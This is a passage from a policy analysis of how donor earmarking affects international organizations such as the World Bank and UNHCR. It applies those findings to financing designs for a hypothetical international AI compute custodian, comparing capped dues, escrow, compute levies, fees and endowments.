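The largest dataset on earmarking covers 342,812 activities that nearly 50 donors funded through more than 340 organizations between 1990 and 2020. Each activity has a score for how tightly the donor restricted the money. A loose restriction on the place, the theme or the part of the organization counts for one point, and a strict one counts for two. A grant for a single project in a single country scores four. Scores of three and four are common, but scores of five or more are very rare.

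In 2020, the mostly rich governments that report their aid to the OECD gave $33.0 billion in earmarked money directly to international organizations. Another $5.4 billion reached organizations through intermediaries such as the Global Fund, which pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. These totals leave out China, which does not report to the OECD. The early records are also patchy, so some of the growth since 1990 may be due to better record-keeping.

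Earmarked money rose from about 51 per cent of the UN system's funding in 2010 to about 61 per cent in 2023, according to figures MOPAN cites from the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation's *Financing the UN Development System* (2025). The share is higher in the UN's development and humanitarian work, which gets less from dues. Unearmarked money, including dues, made up 18.8 per cent of contributions to that work in 2023 (United Nations, 2025).

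That was up from 16.5 per cent in 2022, but only because earmarked money fell faster. Total contributions dropped by 16 per cent in a year, and earmarked money accounted for 95 per cent of the drop. This implies that earmarked contributions fell by about 18 per cent and unearmarked ones by about 5 per cent.

Over a longer period, earmarked money seems to have added to unearmarked money instead of replacing it. According to the United Nations, total funding for this work more than doubled in real terms between 2012 and 2022, while unearmarked funding grew by 25 per cent. These growth rates and the 2022 share imply that unearmarked money made up at least 26 per cent of the total in 2012, so its share fell considerably over the decade.

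These totals cannot show what donors would have done if the UN had refused earmarked gifts. They might have raised their core contributions or spent the money through their own aid agencies. Graham, in *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations*, thinks spending through their own agencies is more likely. Donors use earmarking as a substitute for bilateral aid, so she expects any move back towards core money would probably leave the UN with less overall.

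### What donor control costs

Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023), in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, tested whether earmarking makes projects worse. They expected it to, because staff have to raise the money, keep the donor happy and write extra reports, which leaves less time for the project.

The study covers 7,571 projects that the World Bank, three regional development banks and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD) approved between 1990 and 2020. It counted a project as earmarked if earmarked money paid for any part of it. It compared earmarked projects with the others, using evaluators' ratings of how well the organization had done its own job, on a scale from 1 to 6.

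At the World Bank, earmarked projects scored 0.06 points lower than comparable projects without earmarked money. This is a small difference, equivalent to six projects in every hundred dropping by one grade. But among roughly 3,100 World Bank projects, the earmarked ones cost about 1.5 times as much to supervise as similar core-funded ones.

The study's evidence on quality is weaker than its headline. The effect appears in measures of the Bank's own performance but not in project outcomes. It was statistically significant at only two of the five organizations, the World Bank and the African Development Bank. The Caribbean Development Bank had just 14 projects in the sample, and at IFAD earmarked projects did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance.

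Heinzel and colleagues suggest that extra staff time can make up for the burden of earmarking. The Bank spent much more staff time on earmarked investment projects than on other investment projects. It added less supervision for earmarked loans that go straight into a government's budget, and ratings for those loans seemed to suffer more. However, the separate estimates for the two kinds of loan are too imprecise to settle the question.

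In *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?*, Reinsberg and Siauwijaya (2024) compared whole organizations instead of projects and found that those with a larger share of earmarked money had lower performance ratings. This comparison might pick up burdens on headquarters that project data miss. But a badly run organization may also find it harder to attract core money, in which case its poor performance would explain the earmarking.

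### Which causes which

The same problem affects comparisons of projects. Suppose donors prefer to earmark money for risky projects, which average a rating of 4 whoever funds them, while core money goes to routine projects, which average 4.5. Earmarked projects would then score half a point lower even if earmarking did no harm.

Heinzel and colleagues first adjusted for country, sector, year of approval, project size and whether the project was a pilot. This removes much of the difference in difficulty, but it does not account for pet projects, which a donor supports for political reasons and which might have gone badly under any kind of funding.

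They therefore used a second method, instrumental variables. The World Bank had seventeen types of loan in these years, and donors preferred some to others. Earmarked money supported around 80 per cent of traditional investment loans but only about 35 per cent of loans for policy reform. For each project, the researchers calculated what share of loans of the same type and year had earmarked funding, and used that share to predict whether the project had it too. The prediction depends on the type of loan, so a donor's attachment to a particular project has little effect on it.

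The method works only if the type of loan affects ratings through earmarking alone. Some types do better regardless of earmarking, so the researchers also adjusted for how other projects of the same type and year had performed. Earmarked projects still received lower ratings and cost more.

By their own calculation, though, the rating result would fail if some other influence accounted for 15 per cent of the apparent effect, and the cost result would fail at only 6 per cent. The simpler comparison of costs looks sturdier, because an omitted factor would have to explain nearly half as much as all the existing adjustments together to overturn it.

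Donors might also earmark because they distrust an agency. The researchers who compiled the large dataset tested how donors react to performance, using the ratings that MOPAN gives major organizations every four or five years. They tracked funding from 2000 to 2020 for 48 organizations, some of which MOPAN never rated, and looked at what happened to that funding after a good rating for results.

Earmarked contributions were about 49 per cent higher three years after a good rating, while core contributions did not change. The estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 3 to 117 per cent. Still, it suggests that distrust is not the main reason why donors earmark. If good performers attract more earmarked money, a simple comparison of organizations would make earmarking look less harmful than it is.

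Some of the variation also depends more on the donor than on the agency. The United States and Denmark typically earmark about half of their multilateral funding, while France and Belgium earmark very little, according to Donor Tracker's *Multilateral Funding Tracker*. Donors that differ this much are unlikely to be reacting only to how well each agency is run.

### Whether refugee money follows need

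Distorted spending would be more worrying than extra paperwork. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, is a good place to look for it, because the agency depends almost entirely on voluntary contributions and the need for its work is fairly easy to measure. The conference paper *What Drives Expenditure Allocation in IOs?* (Thorvaldsdottir, Patz and Goetz, 2018) compared UNHCR with the International Organization for Migration (IOM), which began as a transport service for refugees and migrants and still works mostly project by project.

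The researchers took each agency's yearly spending by country from the agency's financial reports and matched it with the number of refugees in each country. They adjusted for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year. In effect, they asked whether an agency spent more in a country when more refugees arrived there. The table converts their main estimates into percentages.

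| | UNHCR, 1973–2015 | UNHCR, 1999–2015 | IOM, 1999–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations (one country in one year) | 5,581 | 2,304 | 2,304 |
| Spending if refugees rise by 10% | +6.0% | +3.8% | +0.6% (may be zero) |
| Spending if other displaced people rise by 10% | +3.3% | +1.7% | +0.9% (may be zero) |

UNHCR clearly spent more where refugee numbers rose, but spending grew more slowly than those numbers. The estimate for the full period implies that when a country's refugee numbers doubled, spending there rose by about 53 per cent, so spending per refugee fell by nearly a quarter. The estimate for the later years implies a fall of about a third.

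The IOM result is uncertain. For every 10 per cent more refugees, the plausible range runs from a 2 per cent fall in spending to a 3 per cent rise, so IOM may have responded a little. IOM's work also extends beyond helping refugees.

To measure donors' influence, the researchers gave each recipient country a score for each year:

score = sum over all donors of (donor's share of contributions × donor's interest in the country)

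They measured interest in two ways, by the distance between donor and recipient and by how much aid the donor gave the recipient directly. In 2015 Japan provided 6 per cent of UNHCR's donations and Sweden 3 per cent, so Japan's interests counted twice as much as Sweden's.

The combined scores explained very little. Only one of the six versions of the test showed a clear effect, for aid ties at UNHCR over the full period. When the researchers looked separately at five large donors, including the United States and Japan, the patterns varied by donor and measure. They later extended the UNHCR data to cover 1967 to 2016 and found that donors affected where the money went, but with limited harm to the agency's mandate. The harm was greatest in prominent refugee crises within Europe.

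This is fairly good evidence that a secretariat that depends on voluntary contributions can still follow its mandate, but the method cannot detect lasting favouritism because it adjusts for lasting differences between countries. If UNHCR always spent more in countries its donors cared about, that extra spending would count as part of those countries' normal level. The distance score is particularly weak here because distances between countries are fixed, so the score changes only when donors' shares of the funding change.

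Donors can also get the spending they want without changing anyone's behaviour, by moving money towards organizations whose spending already resembles their own aid programmes. Schneider and Tobin, cited by Thorvaldsdottir and colleagues, found this pattern among 22 donors and 12 development organizations over almost forty years.

### How staff gain room for manoeuvre

One explanation for UNHCR's record is that its staff were good at raising money and had many donors to ask. Sadako Ogata, who led the agency in the 1990s, described fundraising as her major activity over ten years. A secretariat that can approach several governments may find one that wants to pay for what the staff think is needed. Heinzel and colleagues make the related point that donors who disagree with each other find it harder to discipline staff together, which leaves the staff with more freedom.

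Thorvaldsdottir and colleagues did not test this directly. UNHCR also differs from IOM in having clear duties under the 1951 refugee convention, so its staff may have followed need because the convention gave them a strong argument for doing so, rather than because UNHCR had many donors.

Formal procedures seem to help staff as well. At four multilateral development banks, staff ratings of a country's institutions predicted lending better than measures of donors' strategic interests did. Around 70 per cent of World Bank and International Monetary Fund money goes to countries aligned with the G7, the group of large rich democracies, but that share alone does not show that alignment was the reason for the loans.

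Earmarking may reduce recipient governments' discretion even where secretariat staff keep theirs. At a June 2026 panel, Angela Heucher cited recent research showing that earmarking weakens recipient countries' control over aid projects (Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation, 2026).

### The cuts of 2025 as a test

The American cuts could eventually provide better evidence than any of these studies. Washington cut funding suddenly and for political reasons, to good and bad agencies alike, so an agency's performance is less likely to explain its loss. The cuts were also large. Tamonan reports that the United States gave the UN system $14.3 billion in 2024, three times as much as Germany, the next largest government donor.

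Early work on the recent aid cuts has mostly described the damage. Major donor governments cut aid by more than 23 per cent in 2025, the steepest fall on record, and Otterstedt and De Fraia (2026), in *Aid is shrinking*, expect a further fall of 6.9 per cent in 2026. Some UN organizations lost up to half of their funding, according to MOPAN. Hendra (2026), in *Cut to the Quick*, argues that the loss of voluntary money is already reducing the UN's capacity to carry out its mandates.

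A statistical test would compare agencies that relied heavily on American money with agencies that did not, before and after January 2025. It would have to account for European donors' aid cuts at about the same time, and for a fall in funding that began before the American cuts. The OECD's *Funding to the multilateral development system* reports that contributions to the UN's development work fell by 2.8 per cent in 2023 (the UN's own figure is 16 per cent, presumably because the two count contributions differently) and 9.8 per cent in 2024, largely because money for Ukraine declined. Agencies that had grown quickly on Ukraine money would have shrunk even without the American cuts.

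### How far this applies to inspectors and licensing bodies

The finding on supervision costs probably applies most directly to an AI compute custodian. An inspector who must account separately to three donors loses time much as a World Bank project manager does. The World Bank could add staff to protect project quality, but an inspectorate with a frozen budget would have to take the time from inspections.

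The refugee results are harder to apply to a custodian. Most of the governments that fund UNHCR do not host large numbers of refugees, so a donor usually loses little when the agency follows need. A custodian's largest funders would be the home states of the companies it regulates. The European crises are a closer comparison because they mattered directly to many of UNHCR's main donors. Donor influence did the most harm to the agency's mandate in those crises.

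An AI compute custodian may not have UNHCR's supply of alternative donors either. Many governments and private donors want to help refugees, and one can partly replace another. Fewer would want to pay for inspections of American and Chinese data centres, and those with the strongest interest in paying might be rivals of the state being inspected.

Another limitation is that the studies track where an agency spends money or how evaluators rate a project, while a custodian's most important output would be its decisions. To test those decisions for bias, researchers would need to compare how long staff took over similar applications from large and small payers, and how often they refused them, but there might be only a few such applications a year. A study that compared each country only with its own past, as the UNHCR study does, would also miss any leniency that staff had shown the largest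 payer from the start.

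## Financing designs for an AI compute custodian

An AI compute custodian would have few alternative donors, so its financial rules would have to protect it from the governments and companies it checks.

### What the custodian would spend money on

The closest thing to a blueprint is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligent AI built with today's methods to cause human extinction. The paper contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps in a computation), require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow smaller runs without approval. The ban would cover models like the Chinese DeepSeek-R1, which took about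 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

Before a training run that needs approval, the treaty's technical body gets access to all the code and data. Inspectors check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. The body can ask for copies of the model during training, and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. It also tracks AI chips and checks how their owners use them.

A custodian with these duties would need engineers whom AI companies also want to hire, and buildings secure enough to protect those companies' most valuable secrets. It would also need staff around the clock, because a training run can go wrong at any hour. Each post would take about five people to cover, since a week has 168 hours and one person averages about 35 after holidays and sick leave.

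If the custodian lost staff, it would quickly fall behind on decisions. Suppose ten applications arrive each month and it has just enough reviewers to decide them all. If it loses 40 per cent of those reviewers, it can decide only six a month, and the backlog grows by four. After six months, 24 applications are waiting, and a new applicant waits four months for an answer.

The rest of this section uses a hypothetical budget of $300 million a year, divided as follows.

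| Hypothetical item | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| 900 staff at an average cost of $200,000 | 180 |
| Secure buildings and equipment | 70 |
| Inspections | 30 |
| Law, audit and administration | 20 |
| Total | 300 |

This is about 1.6 times what the IAEA's regular budget provides for nuclear verification, but tiny compared with spending in the industry the custodian would check. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports the four companies' planned investment. The custodian's budget would be about 0.04 per cent of that total, or less than four hours of their spending.

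### What proposals say about who pays

The MIRI draft covers the regular budget in one sentence. Members of the treaty's Executive Council pay assessed contributions on a scale the Council sets. At first the Council has only two members, the United States and China, and it adopts the budget by consensus.

Either government could therefore halt the technical body by refusing to agree a budget or by not paying. If they split a $300 million budget equally, one default would remove $150 million, and no other country would have to fill the gap. The article that sets up the treaty's institutions provides no reserve, due date or penalty for late payment.

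But neither government would need money to influence decisions, because a run that needs approval cannot start until an American and a Chinese inspector have both agreed in writing. Scher and colleagues gave each country this veto because they think no agreement can work without both. On that view, the main financial risk is that one of them lets the technical body run out of money.

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research group Forethought, proposes modelling a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network. AGI means AI that matches the most capable humans at almost all economically relevant mental tasks. Intelsat's members invested capital and paid for the capacity they used, in return for satellite service and a share of the profits.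 Their votes were based on their usage, so the United States began in 1964 with 60.1 per cent of the vote.

Intelsat had a useful rule for budget disputes. A budget needed the American votes plus 12.5 per cent from other members, or 8.5 per cent if members still disagreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 per cent, so the European members could delay a budget but not block it permanently. The United States could still block one by itself.

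The rest of the model suits a custodian less well. Intelsat sold its members a service they wanted, while a custodian would mostly restrict them. If votes were proportional to usage, the biggest users of compute would have the most say over the limits on it. The paper leaves voting shares and enforcement to future work.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author presents as work in progress, proposes that the United States buy 52 per cent of the project's equity and get the same share of the votes. The other founding members would share 15 per cent, and the rest would go to later investors and to countries that agree not to train frontier models. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could probably set the budget alone.

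Other researchers would build part of the checking into the chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) introduce this idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a processor on each chip that could make verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues for this approach on political grounds, since there may be no organization that every country would trust with a close view of its AI programme.

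Such hardware would probably make a custodian cheaper to run by reducing the number of inspectors it needs in data centres. Chip buyers would pay for the equipment as part of the price. The custodian would still need staff to decide which runs to allow and to protect the system that sends approvals to the chips. Its payroll would be smaller, but it could still run out of money.

An earlier survey, Ho and colleagues' *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), sorted possible international bodies by their function, such as building scientific consensus or setting standards. The later proposals are more specific about powers and votes, but they still contain much less detail on what happens when a member stops paying.

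### How the UN pays for its AI panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts to write a yearly report on the opportunities and risks of AI. Although the panel has no power to regulate, its finances show how governments pay for a new AI body when they are reluctant to discuss funding.

The UN General Assembly's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the panel no budget of its own. The Assembly asks the Secretary-General to arrange staff support "within existing resources and mandates" and encourages governments, companies, foundations and other donors to make voluntary contributions, which must be publicly disclosed. A draft the UN (2025) published two months earlier invited the same contributions without requiring disclosure. The final text still lets donors attach conditions.

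When Guterres presented his list of experts in February 2026, a reporter pointed out that the UN expected to run out of money in July, the month the panel was due to present its first report. Guterres replied that he was sure there would be ways to fund a purpose "of global interest" but did not name any, according to a UN transcript.

The Assembly appointed the experts that month by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. According to the UN, the United States called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". It still owes 22 per cent of the cost of any staff time paid for from the regular budget.

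The UN's office for digital technology coordinates the panel's secretariat, and the telecommunications agency ITU and UNESCO supply some of its staff, according to the UN's *FAQ*. UNESCO is short of money because it is about to lose its American dues.

Governments tried to protect the findings of the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for developing countries, reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that UN agencies compete for a shrinking pool of donor money and lobby governments for larger roles in AI. Governments therefore wanted the UN to provide only administrative support, and the panel does not need the UN's approval for what it writes.

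Private money has already caused suspicion about the UN's AI panel. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it assesses. These ties do not show that the donors pay for the panel or influenced its report, but a body with no budget of its own will find it harder to dismiss the suspicion.

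Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI* argued that predictable funding was a precondition for trust in the UN's AI panel. The UN's much older climate science panel also lacks it. According to *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026), scientists working on the climate panel's next reports warned of a funding crunch in an open letter in November 2026.

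### Six ways to raise $300 million

A custodian's members could choose among at least six financing designs. The table shows what happens under each if the largest payer stops paying, and how that payer could influence decisions while it still pays.

| Design | If the largest payer stops | How it could tilt decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Capped dues | The custodian loses a share no larger than the cap | By threatening to pay late or not at all |
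| Dues prepaid into escrow | Work continues until the payer's deposit runs out | By threatening a cut that takes effect years later |
| Pooled gifts, with earmarking banned | The gift disappears at once and leaves no debt | By hinting that it may not give again |
| Levy on installed compute | One company's default is small, but a government can block many companies | Mostly through the government |
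| Fee per authorization | Income falls when a large developer stops applying | The custodian earns more if it approves more |
| Endowment | Nobody has a yearly payment to stop | Through terms set at the start, or control over the investments |

The examples below assume that, under a formula based on computing capacity, American payers would owe 40 per cent of the budget, Chinese payers 20 per cent and everyone else 40 per cent. These shares are also hypothetical, and the American share could well be higher.

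#### Capped dues

A cap limits the damage from one default, but other members have to pay the difference. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars. The last two columns show the reserve the custodian would need to keep working at full speed for two years, which is the soonest a member that stops paying could lose its vote at the UN.

| Cap on any one member | Largest payer owes | All but the two largest owe | Reserve if the largest defaults | Reserve if the two largest default |
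|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 120 | 240 | 360 |
| 22% | 66 | 168 | 132 | 264 |
| 10% | 30 | 240 | 60 | 120 |

Without a cap, covering the largest payer's default would take $240 million, or 80 per cent of a year's budget, compared with about 7 per cent at the UN. Building up that sum over ten years would add 8 per cent to members' dues.

A 10 per cent cap would reduce that reserve to $60 million but double the bill for members other than the two largest. Those members would be paying mostly to check data centres in other countries. They might benefit greatly from that work, but each would benefit just as much if someone else paid.

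Lower shares also weaken a member's threat to stop paying. A one in ten chance of losing the American dues would mean an expected loss of $12 million a year without a cap and $3 million with a 10 per cent cap. The largest payer could also influence the budget total, as large payers do at the UN.

#### Dues prepaid into escrow

Members could instead pay their dues in advance into escrow, an account that an independent trustee holds and pays out under fixed rules. Suppose each member deposits two years of dues when it joins and adds another year's dues every January. The trustee would start with $600 million and send the custodian $25 million a month.

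If the largest payer stops paying, its own $240 million escrow deposit covers its share for two years. A common reserve of the same size would cover the same gap, but the other members would have paid $144 million of it. The escrow deposits also protect the custodian if several members stop paying at once, which a $240 million reserve would not do.

The treaty could also let the custodian keep the deposit of a member that leaves without proper notice, which would give it the security that WHO lacked.

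The trustee has to pay automatically. If each payment needed members' approval, a large payer could block the money without defaulting. The trustee's location also matters, because a government could order a bank in its territory to freeze the account, and American sanctions can reach many dollar payments made elsewhere. Members could reduce this risk by dividing the deposits among several countries and currencies.

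The scheme would be difficult to start because the largest payer's first bill would be $240 million, twice its yearly dues. The payer would have to persuade its legislature to hand over money the custodian would not need until the second year. A legislature that wants to keep its influence over the custodian would see little reason to agree.

A payer could still threaten to skip its next deposit, but this would not affect the custodian's budget until two years later. By then, the payer's government might have changed or other members might have covered the shortfall. Staff would have less reason to worry about the threat when ruling on a particular training run.

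#### Pooled gifts without earmarking

Donors could give money to one fund, with no right to choose what it pays for. This would stop a government from financing the custodian's research while leaving its inspectors short of money. The custodian would also avoid the separate accounts and reports that made earmarked World Bank projects more expensive to supervise.

The fund would offer almost no protection if a donor suddenly stopped giving. A donor that gives $120 million one year can lawfully give nothing the next. It would owe no money and keep its vote, so the other members could only ask it to reconsider. Multi-year pledges would help if donors signed them as binding contracts, but they would then work much like prepaid dues.

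A ban on earmarking also lets donors decide when to give. A government could wait for the custodian's ruling on one of its companies before announcing its contribution, without attaching any condition to the money. Gifts in kind would be a problem too, because a company that lends ten engineers chooses what kind of help it gives.

The custodian might also struggle to find suitable donors. AI companies and their investors have the money, but their gifts would raise the kind of suspicion the UN panel now faces. If the custodian refused their money, it would depend mainly on foundations and on the governments whose influence the fund was meant to limit.

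#### A levy on installed compute

Under a levy, companies would pay according to their computing capacity. Scher and colleagues measure capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents in large data centres, an annual charge of $15 on each would raise $300 million. The $15 is about 0.05 per cent of what such a chip cost in 2025. A company with three million of them would pay $45 million a year.

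The custodian would already have most of the information it needed to bill owners, because the MIRI draft requires any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. A levy would give owners slightly more reason to hide chips, but avoiding $15 a year would matter much less to them than escaping the limits on training.

The rate should depend on the budget. If the charge stayed at $15 while the number of chips doubled, the custodian's income would double, so it would benefit from the growth of the industry it checks. Members could avoid this by approving a budget first and dividing it by total capacity to set the charge. With 40 million H100-equivalents, the charge for a $300 million budget would fall to $7.50.

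The nearest idea at the UN is a voluntary contribution to a global AI fund, which would help countries build up their ability to use AI. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes an option under which large technology platforms would give, for example, 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of certain transactions. Applied to the $725 billion of planned investment, those rates would raise between $73 million and $363 million, so a $300 million budget would require a rate within the range that UN officials have considered. However, the UN report offers only voluntary methods, and a custodian could not rely on companies to volunteer.

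A levy would not spread the cost very widely, because American and Chinese companies would pay 60 per cent of it on the assumed shares. Several companies would split the American part, so a default by one of them might cost the custodian $30 million or $45 million. But a single law forbidding all American companies to pay would cost it $120 million, compared with $66 million if the United States defaulted on dues capped at 22 per cent. A levy therefore protects the custodian from companies better than dues do, but it can leave the custodian more exposed to a government.

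Sanctions have already stopped Iranian payments to the oil pollution funds. Members could reduce this risk by charging for each data centre through the country where it is located, so that an American company would pay through Norway for its servers there. They could also make each government liable for bills that its companies do not pay, so that a blocked levy would become a government debt with penalties.

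The best protection would be to deny new approvals to companies that have not paid. A government that blocked its companies' payments would then also block their training runs, much as a country that left WIPO's patent system would hurt its own inventors. This works only if companies cannot start training runs without approval.

#### A fee for each authorization

Many licensing offices charge applicants, but a fee charged only on approval would give the custodian a financial reason to approve applications. Suppose it receives 100 applications a year and charges $3 million for each one it approves. The fees would cover its whole budget if it approved them all, but refusing ten would lose it $30 million, enough to pay 150 of its staff.

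Charging for every application, whether or not it is approved, removes the custodian's immediate financial reward for approving it. The custodian still has a longer-term incentive to be lenient, because strict decisions could discourage developers from applying and reduce its income the following year. The table compares both kinds of fee with a levy, in millions of dollars.

| | Fee on approval | Fee on application | Levy on installed compute |
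|---|---|---|---|
| 100 applications, all approved | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 100 applications, 10 refused | 270 | 300 | 300 |
| Next year: 80 applications, 10 refused | 210 | 240 | 300 |

The levy brings in the same amount in all three cases because the chips remain installed whatever the custodian decides. Over several years, a very strict custodian might lead companies to buy fewer chips, but its income would not fall if members recalculated the rate each year to match the budget.

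A fee could affect decisions even if everyone at the custodian were honest. A director who needs to close a $30 million budget gap might tell staff to clear applications faster, and faster reviews would probably find fewer problems. Fees would also give developers another reason to keep a run just below the size that requires approval, or to split it into smaller parts.

A fee would also make the custodian depend on a few customers. A developer that submits 40 of the 100 applications pays $120 million a year. It could not boycott the custodian without giving up the runs those applications cover, but it could delay several applications, and the fees that come with them, in a year when it wanted more favorable treatment. A small fee that covers only the cost of checking an application would carry less risk if most of the budget came from other sources.

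#### An endowment

To provide $300 million a year, an endowment paying out 4 per cent annually would have to hold $7.5 billion, about 1 per cent of what the four companies planned to invest in 2026. The largest payer's 40 per cent share would be $3 billion, equal to paying 25 years of its dues in advance.

Once it had paid, that government would have no yearly contribution to withhold, so staff could refuse requests from its companies without risking next year's salaries. The government would probably rather pay $120 million a year, because it could then still threaten to withhold the money.

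An endowment has its own risks. If it were invested in the whole stock market, it would include shares in the companies the custodian regulates, and a refusal by the custodian could reduce the endowment's value. The fund would therefore have to exclude AI developers and chip makers, and would earn less than the market if their shares did well. A government could also freeze investments held in its territory, as it could with deposits in escrow.

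The endowment's income would not grow with the custodian's work either. According to Tom's Hardware, the four companies planned to invest 77 per cent more in 2026 than in the year before. An endowment that is large enough when the custodian opens could be far too small a few years later, whereas members could raise a levy to match the workload.

A smaller endowment could be reserved for the most essential work. Suppose the custodian needs $90 million a year to guard its systems, monitor runs it has already approved and answer emergencies. Endowing this work would take $2.25 billion, and dues or a levy could pay for the rest. Missed payments would then slow new approvals, but the custodian could still monitor existing runs.

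### What happens to permits when the money runs out

Every reserve eventually runs out, so the treaty also has to specify whether companies can train large models when nobody is left to approve the training.

If companies may compute freely once the custodian runs out of money, a government can escape control by defaulting. The largest payer would save $120 million a year and free its companies from the limits. A two-year reserve would only delay this. The government whose companies were closest to a breakthrough would gain the most from defaulting, just when the custodian mattered most.

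If large runs have to stop instead, a government can pressure the others by withholding its payment. The government that can wait longest has the advantage, and this would often be one whose companies have few large runs planned. It could demand looser rules or leave others to cover its share. They would probably pay, because another $120 million is very little for companies that are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in equipment they could not otherwise use for large training runs.

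Under the MIRI draft, a funding lapse would come closer to stopping training. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations cannot start without inspectors present, so a developer would have to wait if none were available. Larger runs are illegal, with limited exceptions, and would remain so during a budget crisis. If each government paid its own inspectors, approvals could continue while the technical body was out of money, though there might be nobody to update the list of permitted methods or track chips.

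A more selective rule would suspend only the defaulter's applications. Suppose the United States stopped paying and its companies accounted for half of the work. The custodian would lose 40 per cent of its income, but it could set aside about half of its applications and keep serving everyone else. The United States could not stop other countries' runs by defaulting, and it would gain nothing unless its companies were willing to ignore the custodian.

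American companies might object that they were being punished for their government's decision. The treaty could let them pay their government's share and keep their place in the queue. That would be fair to the companies, but it would also let the government pass its bill to them. A government that wanted a confrontation could also forbid them to pay.

The treaty could also treat runs in progress differently from new ones by letting a company finish an approved run it had started, on the agreed terms and under the supervision of staff paid from the protected $90 million. If the custodian had no other income, a $240 million reserve would cover that essential work for two years and eight months.

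The rule has to match what the equipment does. If chips needed a fresh digital approval from the custodian for every large run, they would stop when the approvals stopped, whatever the treaty provided. They would keep running if they were designed to stop only on receiving a signal. Engineers might choose between these designs years before diplomats discussed a default, and the choice would be hard to reverse once companies had installed millions of chips.

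Forethought's second proposal separates the power to stop computing from the budget. Its data centres have kill switches that the leaders of every founding country can use, to prevent the United States from seizing control of the project. The switches would still work if the project ran out of money, but any founding government could also use them to stop everyone's work during an unrelated dispute.

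### The case against protecting the money

If the custodian's funding were completely secure, its staff could refuse permits worth billions of dollars, and no government could respond by cutting their budget. They might become slow, resist new methods, or keep limits that no longer made sense. Supporters of withholding contributions to the UN have the same worry about it.

Members could keep control in other ways. They could appoint and dismiss the director, publish the reasons for refusals, let companies appeal to independent judges and make the treaty expire unless members renew it. They could also keep the power to cut the budget but require several large payers and a majority of the other members to agree, so that no single government could cut it alone.

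These controls can bring back the influence that the financial rules were meant to remove. In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council can recall the technical body's director, and any Council member can veto the body's decisions. A director who depends on Washington and Beijing for the job may avoid offending either, even if the budget is secure for ten years. Protected funding would work best if the director also had a fixed term and could be dismissed only on a short list of narrow grounds.

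Oweke argues that too much government involvement in the UN panel damages its scientific credibility, but that scientists working in complete isolation from governments can produce findings that policymakers ignore. Developing countries wanted some link between governments and the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. A custodian needs governments even more than the panel does, because governments would have to enforce its refusals.

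States might also refuse to join. The United States voted against a panel that only writes reports, so it seems unlikely to pay $3 billion for a body that could refuse its companies and that it could not defund. Forethought argues that any feasible international AGI project has to appeal to the United States, and so proposes giving it most of the votes. On this view, states might create a custodian only if its protections were weaker.

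One reply is that each large payer would also be protected from the other. An American president might dislike losing the power to starve the custodian of funds, but would presumably dislike it more if China could do so just as an inspection of Chinese data centres was due. Chinese leaders would have the same worry about the United States, and recent experience at the UN supports it. Both could gain by giving up this power at the same time, for example by putting their deposits in escrow on the same day.

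That bargain depends on how the two governments see the race between their companies. A government that expects its companies to stay ahead may value being able to withdraw easily more than being protected from its rival.

Intelsat offers a more gradual route. In 1964 the United States accepted temporary terms that guaranteed it more than half of the votes, along with a commitment to negotiate permanent ones. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, limited its share to 40 per cent. A custodian could likewise start with ordinary dues and a small reserve, and its treaty could set dates by which members had to fill the escrow account or lower the cap. The largest payer would keep its leverage for the first few years, so the custodian would be weakest while making its first decisions about that payer's companies.
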